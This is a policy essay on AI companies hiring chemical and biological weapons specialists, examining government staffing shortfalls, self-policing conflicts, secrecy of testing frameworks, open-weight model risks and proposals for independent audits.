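Federal law caps ordinary government salaries at a little under $200,000 a year, and most federal scientists earn much less. Anthropic's weapons analysts would start at $245,000. Axios reported that OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Google DeepMind's salary range for a chemist started lower, at $166,000, which an experienced federal scientist might already earn.

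If all 32 openings that Axios counted at Anthropic paid about $265,000, the middle of the analysts' range, the salaries would total $8.5 million a year. That is most of CAISI's regular budget, which also has to cover computing time.

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also blames slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments. The institute is close to the Trump administration, so the complaint isn't only a Democratic one. The institute wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and a part-time reserve of technologists. A weapons chemist who has never trained a model might not qualify as an AI expert, and the reserve would suit AI companies' staff only if they could keep their shares.

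Axios concludes that talent is "flocking to the private sector instead of government." That is a fair reading of the vacancies, but the staffing figures don't show that the people who left DHS went to AI companies. Some probably retired or moved to other agencies. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* reports that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government, but that figure concerns computer scientists more than chemists. Some individuals have moved. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, now leads national security strategy work at OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though her field is defence policy, not weapons science. It is well established that the government has lost capacity and that companies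 are trying to hire the same kind of people, but not how many have moved from government to AI companies.

### Companies that judge their own products

The usual objection to this hiring is that it concentrates risk, partly by creating conflicts of interest. The Next Web points out that the firms building the most dangerous capability are also "deciding how to fence it in." Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects that letting AI labs police their own models weakens independent checks, according to *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of the Associated Press story. Stephanie Hare's complaint about missing rules is also relevant, because a specialist who disagrees with a release has no regulator to call.

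The best argument for having these specialists work at AI companies is that companies have access to the models and can act quickly. A specialist at a company can test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse, read real conversations and get a filter changed the same week. For example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra before its release after SecureBio found that one version's refusals had weakened. A government agency working through formal rules could hardly have made that correction in time.

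However, an outside group noticed the fault. The episode supports having specialists at the company to make repairs, but not letting them decide alone whether the repairs are good enough. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices. The suit, which OpenAI calls unfair, could make some of those practices public.

The government's recent record does not inspire much confidence either. This summer it temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Taking the decision away from a company improves it only if the new decision-maker listens to someone who understands the hazard.

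### Tests and rules that nobody outside can read

In a paper on auditing, Brundage et al. (2026) warn that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. For weapons safeguards this is partly unavoidable, because publishing test answers and filter rules could help an attacker.

Moving the work into government would not currently make it more open. An executive order of 2 June told a group led by the National Security Agency to work out how developers should give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The White House has since decided to keep the framework secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the public shouldn't read much into this, because the science of testing is so young that there isn't much to hide, and because the private sector knows more about AI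 safety. The second point is probably true, but it makes secrecy harder to defend, because officials who know less than the companies have more to gain from letting other experts correct them. The framework also concerns cybersecurity, so it wouldn't help much with nerve agents even if it were public.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests copying the approach used in export controls. For decades the US government published the thresholds at which a product needed a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies knew when the rules applied to them without learning which encryption the government could break.

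This would be harder for weapons, because the length of an encryption key can be measured in bits, but there is no comparable unit for help with a chemical weapon. A company could still publish more than it does without endangering anyone, including the number of chemists who rated a model, how much they disagreed and how many harmless chemistry questions its filter blocks. Anthropic already publishes some of this.

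### Sensitive knowledge in a few private firms

The threat models and test questions that specialists write could leak. Governments have long guarded such material with security clearances and criminal penalties. AI companies have much less experience of this, and their record so far is mixed. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the company began a limited release. It also mentions that Anthropic accidentally exposed source code for its Claude Code application. There are no reports that anyone obtained specialists' files, but similar security failures could expose them.

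One reply is that a few well-guarded companies are safer than fifty poorly guarded ones. Another is that companies can share safeguards without sharing everything behind them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, exists partly for this. It recently drafted a common scale that scores jailbreaks from zero to three on how much they help an attacker, how widely they work, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. The scale is for hacking, but a chemist could score jailbreaks on the same four criteria.

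The replies conflict, because each threat model that a member shares is another copy that could be stolen. The Forum can therefore spread weapons knowledge safely only in a less detailed form. In addition, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum in July, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

The arrangement that NNSA and Anthropic tried is probably better, because it leaves the most dangerous knowledge with people who already know how to guard it. But it needs a government with specialists to spare, and no agency seems to have offered an AI company anything similar for chemical weapons or explosives.

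Putting everything in government hands is also risky. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects national security agencies to take more control of AI and thinks some of that is justified, but he warns that trusting them blindly could leave the most powerful models with intelligence services or "capricious political appointees." The way CAISI lost its director in April makes this worry plausible. The danger is smaller for a nerve agent test than for control over who may use the models, because a secret answer key gives an official little power over anyone.

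### Developers without weapons specialists

The last part of the objection seems to me the strongest, though it is more about who gets left out than about concentration. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with published policies on the most serious risks. They include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the three that advertise for weapons specialists. None is Chinese, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run without filters and retrain to stop refusing.

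Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first that could really help a novice with a difficult step in making a chemical weapon, and the company blocks the help after its chemists notice. If the estimate holds, this would delay the help by about four months, because an open model could give it in May and nobody could withdraw that model afterwards.

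The delay for a particular hazard could be longer or shorter than Epoch's four months, which is an average for general ability. A model may catch up in programming well before it catches up in laboratory chemistry. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's whole AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. That estimate isn't directly comparable, because it includes closed Chinese models and excludes open models from other countries, but it suggests that the delay isn't fixed at four months.

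A delay of months helps only if someone uses it to put other defenses in place. Governments could tighten controls on a chemical's sale or warn suppliers about suspicious orders, which would hinder an attacker whichever model he used. Both measures require officials who understand the weapon, such as those DHS has been losing. The delay also matters less for explosives, because an open model from last year may already be able to provide the instructions.

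Filters on popular products still do some good after an open model has become as capable. The Las Vegas bomber used ChatGPT, presumably because it was familiar, and many attackers lack the patience or skill to set up their own model. A filter on ChatGPT stops or exposes some of them, but it won't stop a careful chemist with a computer good enough to run an open model.

Outside testers can do some of the work that small developers cannot do themselves. NIST says its centre CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. An assessment can warn the public, but it can't remove the copies people have already made. Removing dangerous text before training would do more, since every copy of the model would have that protection, but a small developer would need a specialist, or a list from one, to know what to remove. Large companies could help most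 by sharing a list of subjects to leave out, which would reveal much less than a threat model.

### Who would check the specialists

Most of the proposed remedies bring in outsiders. Whether the outsiders would need to know about weapons depends on what they have to check.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that OpenAI wants a federal framework similar to Illinois's SB 315, which provides for independent audits, and wants it to override state laws on the same risks. In October the company also backed annual independent audits in a letter to California's governor. An auditor could check that a company ran the tests it promised, kept its classifiers on and recorded who approved the release. An engineer used to checking records could do that without knowing any chemistry. If the auditor instead had to judge whether the company was right, for example whether three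 chemists' conflicting ratings were enough to support Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, the audit would need another weapons chemist.

Procedural audits are useful because companies sometimes fail to do what they promised, but a company that follows its rules would pass one even if those rules contained a mistake about chemistry. Substantive audits are hard to staff because of the shortage described above. Audit firms would have to outbid Anthropic and OpenAI for the same few specialists, and anyone with experience of AI safeguards probably gained it at a company that needs auditing.

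A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor but would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations. Under Senator Maria Cantwell's stricter framework, published in October, auditors would verify before a release that a developer meets federal safeguards, and NIST would write standards for catastrophic risks that include chemical and biological threats, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Writing and applying those standards would both require specialists.

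Embedding evaluators inside a company goes further than a yearly audit, because they could watch a test as it happens and ask why someone dropped a question. Anthropic's own proposals come close to this. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would make companies let independent evaluators review models routinely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* explains that, under the framework behind the bill, evaluators could also state publicly whether they agreed with the company. That right matters more than working inside the company, because evaluators are of little use to the public if they can't share what they see.

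The draft oddly leaves out chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, though. It would let the government block a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the harm came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. As Politico described the bill, a model that helped someone attack a thousand people with poison gas would not meet the test. The framework's four categories of catastrophic risk omit the same weapons. Anthropic advertises for specialists in all three, and its scaling policy has a threshold for chemical weapons, so it clearly doesn't consider these weapons a trivial risk. Evaluators hired to satisfy such a law would need biologists but not chemists.

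Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the proposal best suited to the shortage. He wants a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund it, and a board with an independent majority would run it. It would test models for up to 30 days before release, though testing would be voluntary at first. As a private body, it could presumably pay more than the civil service, and one team of weapons chemists could serve every developer instead of each company hiring its own. It could also compare different companies' models on the same secret questions, which no company can do with its rivals' models.

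The plan is weak because the companies would pay the people who judge them. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all welcomed it, which makes it easier to start but raises a slight concern about its independence. Hassabis lists hacking, biology and deception among the things to test, so chemists would be involved only if their subject were added later. He wants the rules to cover open models from any country but has not explained how an American body would make Chinese companies comply.

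Small developers could start with something more modest, such as the example safety and security framework that METR (2025) has put into the public domain. It draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and contains sample wording and blanks to fill in. METR doesn't claim that it reduces risks to an acceptable level. A lawyer could complete most of it, but whoever fills in the risk tiers has to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, and copying another company's answer would also copy its mistakes.

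The president opposes binding rules and could veto any federal version of these ideas. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin thinks popular measures could still pass, or be added to bills that have to become law anyway.

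More money for CAISI might fit that description. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but a House spending ceiling has limited a narrower bill to $20 million. At Anthropic's rates, ten weapons specialists would cost about $2.7 million a year, which is more than a quarter of the centre's current regular budget and about an eighth of a $20 million one. The government would still need permission to pay them that much.
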